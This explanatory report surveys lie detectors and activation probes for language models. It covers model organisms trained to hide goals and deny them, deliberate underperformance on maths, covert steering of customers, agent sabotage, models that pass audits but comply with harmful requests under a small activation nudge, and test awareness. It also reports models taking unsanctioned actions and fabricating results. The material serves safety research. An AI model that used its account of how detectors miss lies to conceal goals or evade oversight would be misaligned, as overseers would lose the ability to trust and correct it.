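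The direction of the change is surprising, because averaging usually narrows the spread of scores and so lowers the 99th percentile. Short replies could explain it. Suppose that 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring about 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 pooled tokens score high, so the 99th percentile of token scores is about 0. But two of the 100 replies have a high average, so a cutoff that flags no more than 1% of replies has to be about 3. Lies scoring between 0 and 3 then go undetected.

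The correction does not affect the AUROCs, so the probe still ranks lies well in these scenarios, but it catches fewer of them at the stated false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their first test set, Varied Deception, consists of trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answers each question twice, once under a system prompt that encourages honesty and once under one that gives it a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role or a direct instruction. There are 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

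The detectors differ in what they read:

- Apollo Research's probe averages its score over the tokens of the reply.
- The follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. Its training examples include models that lied and then confessed, and models that lied and then denied it.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply. It uses how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each, so it needs no activations.
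- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the reply and the model's written reasoning, without the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detected lie.

Cooney and colleagues fitted the first three detectors separately to each model and set cutoffs that 1% of ordinary replies would exceed. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

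This relation is weak for the probes. Apollo Research's probe had the same balanced accuracy, 0.84, on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study, and on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least capable. It did best, at 0.95, on three models of intermediate capability. The median over all models was also 0.84. If 1% of the honest replies in this test exceeded the cutoff, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 would mean that the probe caught 69% of the lies.

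Part of the reasoning judge's improvement may come from written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which answer without writing their reasoning first. On the other models, it was 0.74 to 0.99.

### Lies that training instils

When a model lies because its prompt asks it to, a probe may respond to the prompt, which is still in the model's context, rather than to the lie. The more worrying case is a model that learned during training to conceal something. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. Some assume the user is a woman, or assume the user is a man. Others invent academic citations, favour themselves over competing models, or deliberately get maths questions wrong when the questions are in English.

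To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions written for that behaviour, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits for consistency. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on these answers. In the tests, an auditor asks the model directly about its hidden behaviour and about things it has no reason to hide. For example, the auditor also asks a model with a secret belief about the user's gender whether it knows the user's hair colour.

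The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

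Apollo Research's probe and the follow-up probe ranked the trained lies equally well, but Apollo Research's probe was almost useless at its cutoff. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The scores still contain some information about the lies, but an auditor would need labelled answers from the model under investigation to choose a better cutoff.

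The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts about the user's gender to Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning it. Apollo Research's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 on these prompted denials, so it does not recognise this kind of lie even when a prompt produces it. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. A simple rotation of the relevant direction would not explain that decline, because the researchers refitted the probe to each model organism. The fine-tuned model may no longer represent its denial as a lie, or may do so in a form that this probe cannot detect.

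### Why the reasoning judge did better

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, far above the probes, but the design of the test favoured it. The system prompts behind the training data told the models to reason explicitly about their hidden behaviour, so the model organisms learned to state in their reasoning what they deny in their replies. Cooney and colleagues then discarded any answer whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the judge was tested only on lies that had already been identified from the same reasoning.

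Let v be the share of all lies that the reasoning reveals. If the judge catches a share c₁ of these and a share c₂ of the rest, then overall it catches

v·c₁ + (1 − v)·c₂.

Suppose the reasoning reveals 60% of lies, and the judge catches 90% of those and 10% of the others. The judge then catches 58% of all lies, but a test that includes only the lies revealed in the reasoning gives 90%. Nobody can correct for this by estimating the share of lies that the reasoning reveals, because lies that leave no trace there are never counted.

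The models also had no instruction or incentive to keep the belief out of their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues note that a model that can control its reasoning could make the judge's task harder, and they attribute the 0.82 partly to their method.

### What a trained model believes

The filter was there because researchers often cannot tell whether a model in their tests is lying, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. It may still represent the sky as blue, in which case the claim is a lie. It may have come to believe the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false.

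A probe that gives a low lie score has failed only if the model is lying. If the model is sincere or produces the sentence by reflex, the low score is correct, but the researcher will record it as a missed lie. A high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may be responding to some other difference between the trained topic and the control questions. Results on older model organisms, whether negative or positive, are therefore weaker evidence about probes than they seem.

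Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Cooney and colleagues tested their own models on tasks where the hidden belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where a verb's form can depend on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time. An earlier model organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

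Asking the model what it believes often does not solve the problem. Many earlier model organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B. The unmodified version of that model confessed to four of the hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, although nobody had trained it to show any of them. The two unmodified Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of questions.

Evidence of what a model believes can also come from its internals or its training. For instance, it may have learned a well-known fact before anyone gave it a reason to deny it. Each method is circular in the same way as the reasoning filter, because researchers can build tests only from lies that some method already exposes. Cooney and colleagues suggest that lies exposed by one method may also be easier for other methods to detect. If so, even a detector that never sees the reasoning could seem more accurate than it is.

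Role-play complicates this further because a prompt may change what the model believes while it plays the part. Ghosh found that the results of truth probes change with an assumed role, which would fit this possibility. However, the model's answers hardly depended on the directions those probes use.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, Liars' Bench, from 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models. Its seven datasets include lies told on instruction, attempts to convince another party of something false, concealed insider trading, and lies by two kinds of model organism. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to examine why probes fail. When the cutoff is set so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions have near-chance balanced accuracy on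 most of the datasets.

In the hardest dataset, a model is asked about hazardous subjects and denies knowing answers it has given elsewhere. In Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged none of the lies at its cutoff.

A probe can rank replies well on this dataset without detecting what the model believes. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The model had been shown to know the answer in 78 of these replies, and had not in 112.

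The first directions tested were based on roles. The model played honest and deceptive characters, including some who know an answer but deny it, and the direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of character. On three of the four models, such a direction at the middle layer ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. On Llama's identically worded denials, however, its AUROC was within the range of 1,000 random directions. It had responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was true.

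A second direction came closer to what an auditor would want. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The result is promising, but a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

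Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that result relied on cutoffs based on the honest answers in each dataset, which an auditor would not normally have.

Some of these misses may be errors in the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues checked a related dataset in which models choose wrong answers to the same kind of question. An automated reviewer disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. They estimate that about a third of the underlying questions may have faulty answers, but do not know how much this affects published results.

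### Whether more varied lies help

One possible reason for these failures is that researchers train detectors on text that the model did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting about 200,000 examples in 12 settings where models produced the lies themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than fitting a probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on kinds left out, barely above simply asking the model. Combining more datasets did not help.

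Detection carried over mainly between lies that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art helped detectors recognise deliberately weak chess play, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. However, a second review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may have been correct judgements. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may not know why it gave an answer, in which case training could not teach it to report the reason.

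Another response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of building a general lie detector. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) choose training instructions to match a particular kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of the differences in probe performance to the choice of these instructions, and advises organisations to use a separate probe for each threat that concerns them. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo Research's probe on the data from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied widely between models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. However, Varied Deception mixes many motives for lying, so it is not a fair test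 of a probe aimed at one of them.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using a larger training set and more complex probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, a set they called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). Nearly all the training lies contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation. This avoids most of the difficulty of determining what the model believes, because a reader can label the transcript without examining the model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

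Most of the examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a one-word answer. In testing, the researchers add a similar question to a transcript, write both possible answers for the model, and compute

contrast = s(denial) − s(admission),

where s is the probe's score for a falsehood. After a lie, the denial is false and the admission true, so the contrast should be high. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

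The simplest probe in the study averages linear probes from six layers. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations from those layers and from all tokens in the last exchange. On the three largest models, detection improved with the number of training examples and had not levelled off at about 153,000. Every sample contained all 28 groups, so this result shows the benefit of more examples but not of more kinds of lie. The contrast with the results of Hopkins and colleagues may also come from cleaner labels, larger models or reading activations instead of a trained answer.

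### Detecting sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that use tools to carry out ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to pursue a side task that the user had not requested. The probes were meant to flag every step from the start of the side task onwards, using a follow-up question after each tool call. The researchers compared the probes with text-only monitors, which had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

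The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text-only monitors. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The probes also took much less compute to run. They did far worse on the smallest models in each family. On agents built on Kimi K3, the average of linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the axial probe.

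Part of the probes' advantage may come from information the text monitors never saw, because the agent's activations can reflect the instruction to pursue the side task. But a probe that only detected this instruction would do badly, because steps before the side task began counted as negative examples. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning would be a harder comparison, but Hollinsworth and colleagues left them out because they expect future models' reasoning to be less reliable as evidence.

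The researchers also set each cutoff at the 99th percentile of scores on the test's own harmless steps, so the catch rates do not show whether a cutoff chosen beforehand would hold. Apollo Research's probe had failed on this point. A 1% false positive rate per step also adds up over a long run. If errors were independent, a harmless run of 50 steps would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of setting off at least one false alarm. Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also name false alarms as a possible obstacle to real use.

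### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The FIBS probes also detected lies with no evidence in the transcript, although their training data contained almost no such lies. In one test, a hint changed the model's answer to a question that it had answered the same way in all ten attempts without the hint. In another, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a model without the same censorship labelled the answers. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the political answers for every model but the smallest. This test included only answers labelled clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so borderline answers might lower the scores.

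Hidden goals allow the most direct comparison with the Institute's results. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused one model organism for each of the Institute's seven behaviours and added one of their own. Their axial probe had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with secret beliefs about gender. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the Institute's follow-up probe on its 13 models. The samples differ, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a monitor could recognise it from the reasoning, and an honest denial only if the monitor did not flag it, so their sample is also weighted towards lies that another method can detect.

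A simpler method that doesn't read activations had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the probe's. It asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes". The models gave "No" a relatively higher probability when they had lied, even though they had learned to deny lying, and the probe added little to this measure on average.

The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the remaining model organism, which gets English maths questions wrong on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this habit when it is asked. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but the example also makes the model's denial contradict something stated earlier, which is the kind of lie the probe was trained on. The probe may therefore have missed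 a real lie in the first test and done better in the second because the lie was easier to detect.

FAR.AI's model organism shows how an accurate probe could still wrongly reassure an auditor. The model steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they ask about renting computer hardware, and it denies doing so. It behaves normally with users on the free plan. The probe catches 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate when the system prompt describes a business customer, but it flags only 2% when the prompt describes a free user and the model denies the same goal.

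Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different character for free users, one that may sincerely "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who used the free plan would get a denial that scored well for honesty, while the model continued to mislead business customers. To detect the goal, an auditor would have to question the model in a context where it adopts the character that pursues that goal.

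The FIBS training data is largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several fields. It is used to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform on larger models.

### Misleading without lying

Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Suppose an agent writes to a client, truthfully, that a fund returned 8% last year, charges low fees and has 2,000 investors, but leaves out that a regulator is investigating the fund. The letter is deceptive, but a probe that detects truth perfectly would give every sentence a good score, so the letter's average score would also be good. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading true statements from what their probes aim to detect.

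Such cases may be more common than outright lies in commercial settings. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 language models on tasks based on 159 scenarios from US court cases. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity to misrepresent or conceal an important fact, but did not instruct it to do so. The models committed fraud more often by concealment than by misrepresentation. Without added pressure, the overall fraud rate was 3.0% when they advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message and 21.4% when they acted on the user's behalf. The study did not test probes, but a monitor that checks only whether statements are true would target the less frequent kind of fraud.

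Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions or roles are not limited to false statements in the same way. Apollo Research's recipe uses only true facts, and many of the deceptive characters behind the role-based directions mislead by controlling what they disclose. In a small experiment by Al Zami and colleagues, steering along such a direction made a model less likely to reveal a hidden fact, so the direction has some connection with withholding information. This does not show that it could detect misleading omissions that nobody asked for, and these directions also respond to wording and instructions.

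Another way to detect concealment is to ask the agent a follow-up question, which can turn an omission into a false statement. Sabotage is an action and so is neither true nor false, but if an agent that sabotaged a task is asked whether it did anything the user had not asked for, the answer "No" is false. The FIBS probes could detect sabotage only through such answers. A monitor could similarly ask the agent whether its letter to the client left out anything important.

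This works only if the model represents the omission as important, and the question may have to be specific. In the long runs of BashArena, a general question about unrequested actions produced false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked instead about "a hidden side task", which they knew some of the agents had. Someone monitoring the letter to the client would have to choose the question without knowing about the investigation.

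## What a probe-based safety claim would have to show

A probe's catch rate and false positive rate measure only the probe's performance, so a safety claim about the model also depends on how often the model lies and whether those lies resemble the ones in the test.

### From a catch rate to a lie rate

Suppose a model gives a million replies, of which one in a thousand is a lie, and a probe checks them all. The probe catches 73.2% of the lies, the corrected figure for Apollo Research's probe, and flags 1% of the honest replies.

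| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 732 | 268 | 1,000 |
| Honest replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,722 | 989,278 | 1,000,000 |

The probe flags 73.2% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies. Because honest replies are so much more common, only about 7% of the flagged replies are lies. Lies make up about 0.027% of the cleared replies, compared with 0.1% of all replies.

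If π is the share of lies among all replies, t the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

lies among flagged replies = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)),

lies among cleared replies = (1 − t)π / ((1 − t)π + (1 − f)(1 − π)).

When lies are rare, the share of lies among cleared replies is close to π(1 − t)/(1 − f), which is 0.27π here. The probe cuts the lie rate by almost three quarters however low it starts, but the remaining rate depends on the original lie rate, π, which the probe does not measure.

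The probe is useful for screening, because reviewers who read the replies it flags would find about one lie in every 15, compared with one in every 1,000 replies picked at random. But its scores don't certify the model's behaviour. A bank that wanted fewer than one lie in 10,000 replies would still get nearly three, even if it blocked every reply the probe flagged. At this lie rate, the probe would have to catch about 90% of lies to meet the bank's limit.

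The number of flags is a poor measure of how often the model lies. A model that never lied would set off 10,000 false alarms in a million replies, and the 1,000 lies add only 722 to that total. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 1.07% would have nearly the same effect, and nobody knows a probe's false positive rate on new conversations that precisely.

The calculation also assumes that the model's lies are as easy to catch as the role-play lies behind the 73.2% figure. The same kind of probe's median result on lies instilled by fine-tuning corresponds to catching about 5% of them at a 1% false positive rate. If the probe in the example caught 5% of lies, it would miss 950 of the 1,000, and 0.096% of cleared replies would be lies, almost the same share as without the probe.

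### How many lies a test needs

Testers can replace an assumed catch rate with a statistical bound. If a probe misses a share m of lies, the chance that it catches all of n independent lies is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 0.01, this drops below 0.05 at n = 299. If a probe catches about 300 verified lies without a miss, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of lies. If it misses one, they need 473 lies to make the same claim, and if it misses two, they need 628. A probe with a 73.2% catch rate would miss about 80 of 300 lies.

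The lies used to test a probe have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Varied Deception, a dataset built by Cooney and colleagues, has about 5,000 replies. Roughly half are lies, but these come from only 64 system prompts. If a probe's success depended entirely on the prompt, a perfect result would count as only 64 successes and would support only the claim that the probe misses fewer than 4.6% of lies. The test is equivalent to somewhere between 64 and 2,500 independent cases.

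The bound also covers only lies like those in the sample. A perfect score on 300,000 lies about trivia would give a very tight bound for such lies but none for denials of a hidden goal.

A claim about undetected lies also needs a bound on the lie rate. Suppose testers establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of replies are lies, and with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 1% of lies. If both bounds hold, fewer than one reply in 100,000 is an undetected lie. Either bound could be wrong, so confidence in the combined claim is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

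### Several probes on the same activations

Combining probes seems like an easy way to reduce misses. If two probes each miss 26.8% of lies and their misses are independent, both will miss only 7.2% of lies (0.268²). Three such probes would all miss only 1.9%.

However, some lies are harder to detect than others. Suppose each probe misses 10% of easy lies, which make up four fifths of the total, and 94% of hard ones. Each still misses 26.8% overall. Even if the probes err independently within each group, both miss

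0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.94² = 0.185,

or 18.5% of all lies. Nearly all of these are hard lies, and adding more probes of the same kind would barely reduce them. Meanwhile, flagging a reply whenever either probe fires can double the false positive rate.

Probes on the same activations can miss the same lies for several reasons. If they share training data, they may learn the same shortcut. Most of the existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed to distinguish honesty from obedience. Fel and colleagues found that further training can also damage probes at many layers at once. And if the model does not represent its statement as false, no probe can find such a representation.

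A monitor that reads the transcript is probably a better second check than another probe, because its errors have different causes. To find out how much it adds, testers have to run the probe and the monitor on the same verified examples and count the lies that both miss.

### The argument for a claim about beliefs

The strong hope for lie detectors requires more than catching individual lies. In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues sketch how to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to self-exfiltrate", that is, to copy itself out of its developer's control. They use a format from safety engineering that separates claims, evidence and assumptions, so readers can see where support is missing. The detector's error rates come from a contest in which a red team builds models, some of which lie, and a blue team tries to identify the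 lies. In simplified form, the argument has six steps.

1. The model denies having the goal, and the detector does not flag the denial. An auditor can observe this directly.
2. The detector catches a known share of lies at an acceptable false positive rate. Researchers have measured this, but the results are too weak. Even after heavy tuning, the best single-layer detector that did not read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1. At a 1% false positive rate, this would mean catching about 83% of lies.
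3. The red team's examples are real lies, which requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The evidence is partial. For example, models that Cooney and colleagues trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions, though this written reasoning may not reflect what the model computes internally.
4. The models do not make their lies easier to catch during the contest than in real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this for lie detection.
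5. The red team makes its lies at least as hard to detect as the training of a frontier model would. There is no evidence for this yet. Cooney and colleagues did not train their own models to evade detectors, and red teams have far less computing power and data than frontier developers.
6. The error rates translate into a probability about this particular model. The calculation is simple, but it needs a starting probability that the detector can't supply.

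The last step limits what a detector can contribute. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the goal and knows it, and assume that such a model would always deny it. After a denial that the detector does not flag, the probability becomes

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If a detector catches 73.2% of lies and has a false positive rate of 1%, a 50% probability that an answer is a lie falls to 21% when the detector doesn't flag it. To end below 5%, the probability would have to start at 16% or less. If the detector catches only 5% of lies at the same false positive rate, the probability falls from 50% to 49%. Asking the same question ten times would help less than it seems, because a detector that misses a lie once will probably miss it again.

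Cooney and colleagues are somewhat optimistic about the fourth step. Because researchers can check automatically whether a lie has escaped a detector, a red team could train its models to evade detection, which would counteract any tendency to lie clumsily during tests. But that training might also change what the models believe, which would undermine the third step. Cooney and colleagues do not expect that anyone can currently make the whole argument with high confidence. They expect it to take several rounds of such contests, and are unsure whether fully satisfactory arguments will ever be possible.

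### Models that pass tests of both behaviour and activations

Behavioural tests can also miss unsafe behaviour. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply after a small change to their activations. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what a test without intervention can certify and what an intervention reveals.

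They started from three safety-trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each, they fine-tuned a harmful version and compared the average activations of the two versions on harmful prompts at a middle layer. This gave a direction d of length 1 from the safe model towards the harmful one. They then defined a fixed nudge,

h′ = h + 0.06·ρ·d,

where ρ is the average length of the safe model's activations at that layer. The nudge is therefore 6% as long as a typical activation, and it leaves the original model's behaviour largely unchanged. Finally, they trained a third version, the "dissociated" model, to refuse harmful requests normally and comply with them under the nudge. Other parts of the training objective kept its ordinary outputs close to those of the original and pulled its middle-layer activations towards those of the harmful version.

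On direct harmful requests, the dissociated models were at least as safe as the originals. Jailbreak success rates gave no consistent warning, since they were higher for the dissociated Llama model and lower for the dissociated Gemma model. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues also trained a probe on the original model to distinguish refusals from compliant replies, then kept it frozen. It gave no warning either, since its AUROC was about 1.0 on both the original and the dissociated models.

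The probe was correct about what it measured, since a dissociated model does still refuse. But it measures only the activations that occur, which do not show what the model would do if they were slightly different. To find that out, the researchers searched for small disturbances at one layer that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Their Latent Vulnerability Score is the median, over cases, of how much safety the model loses per unit of disturbance. A model that loses three times as much safety as another under the same small disturbance scores about three times as high.

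| Test | Original models | Dissociated models |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Vulnerability Score at the targeted layer, relative to the original | 1 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Harmful compliance under the searched-for disturbance | 3–48% | 54–86% |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps before compliance reaches 80% | 10–25 | 5 |

Random disturbances of the same size produced harmful compliance in at most 12% of cases, so the effect depends on the direction of the disturbance. The tests also used different disturbances from the nudge used in training, so they are less likely to have merely triggered a memorised response.

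The study shows that such models can exist. The researchers built them on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. An auditor would also find the results hard to use without the original model for comparison. One original model complied in 48% of cases under the disturbance, close to the 54% of the least vulnerable dissociated model, so there is no obvious cutoff for failing a model.

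How much the audit gap matters depends on who can access the activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add a nudge or fine-tune it, but a customer of a hosted model normally can't. A bound on misbehaviour in ordinary use could therefore hold for a dissociated model. If the bound is meant to cover tampering, testers have to include tampering in the test.

### Tests that the model recognises

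Internal evidence may also help when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model that knows it is being tested could behave well in an evaluation and differently in use. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, and warns that without this access governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment from its behaviour without substantial further experiments. The evaluation organisation METR also said test awareness was its main concern about the alignment assessment in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model.

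Finding a problem inside a model does not show how often it will affect behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. The UK AI Security Institute later asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The June analysis had identified a relevant tendency, but that qualitative finding could not have predicted a rate of about one run in five.

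### Probes that screen requests

The most direct current use of probes is to screen for misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is the public version and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and is available to vetted users. On Fable, a probe runs on the activations for all traffic and passes anything it identifies as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

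A second stage that checks each of the probe's flags can reduce the false alarms in the earlier example. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 732 real cases and 5% of the 9,990 false alarms. About 659 real cases and 500 false alarms remain, so 57% of the final flags are correct instead of 7%. The second stage never sees the 268 real cases that the probe missed, and it rejects some that the probe caught, so the overall catch rate falls from 73.2% to about 66%. The probe's cutoff should therefore be low enough to miss few real cases, even if it produces many false alarms.

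Flagging a harmless request by mistake also has fairly minor consequences in this system. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic accepts that the safeguards will block some benign uses. The safeguards triggered consistently in all of its tests of cyber capability, and it describes getting around them as extremely difficult but not impossible. It reached that judgement by having internal and outside testers attack the whole system, instead of relying on the probe's accuracy on stored examples.

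### Activations translated into words

Anthropic also uses a method that has no fixed list of properties to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ,

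L = average of |h − ĥ|².

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. The trained systems capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions can still leave out a good deal. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because the researchers first train both models on summaries of text and then penalise drift from that style.

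The method proved useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This hypothesis led the researchers to the training data, which confirmed it. In the faulty examples, someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

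Some descriptions are also causally connected to what the model does. When the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. This changed the rhyme in about half the attempts.

The descriptions can also contain false statements, such as that a text mentions a particular king when it only refers to his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. No independent record shows whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. Signs of test awareness appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. These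 results support comparisons between groups of transcripts, but they do not give an error rate for a single reading, because a description might mention testing just because a text looks artificial.

The September system card used the method on Mythos 5.1. An investigator built on Claude looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had said, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one case, the model claimed that a new strategy for a browser game had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions at those words indicated that it was inventing the result. In other cases, the model seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway.

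Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment. But the investigator mainly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, so its findings don't show how common the patterns are or what the monitoring missed. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the readings might not hold for the released version.

### How much weight internal measures carry

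The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 turned such readings into scores. The forum writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 received such a score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

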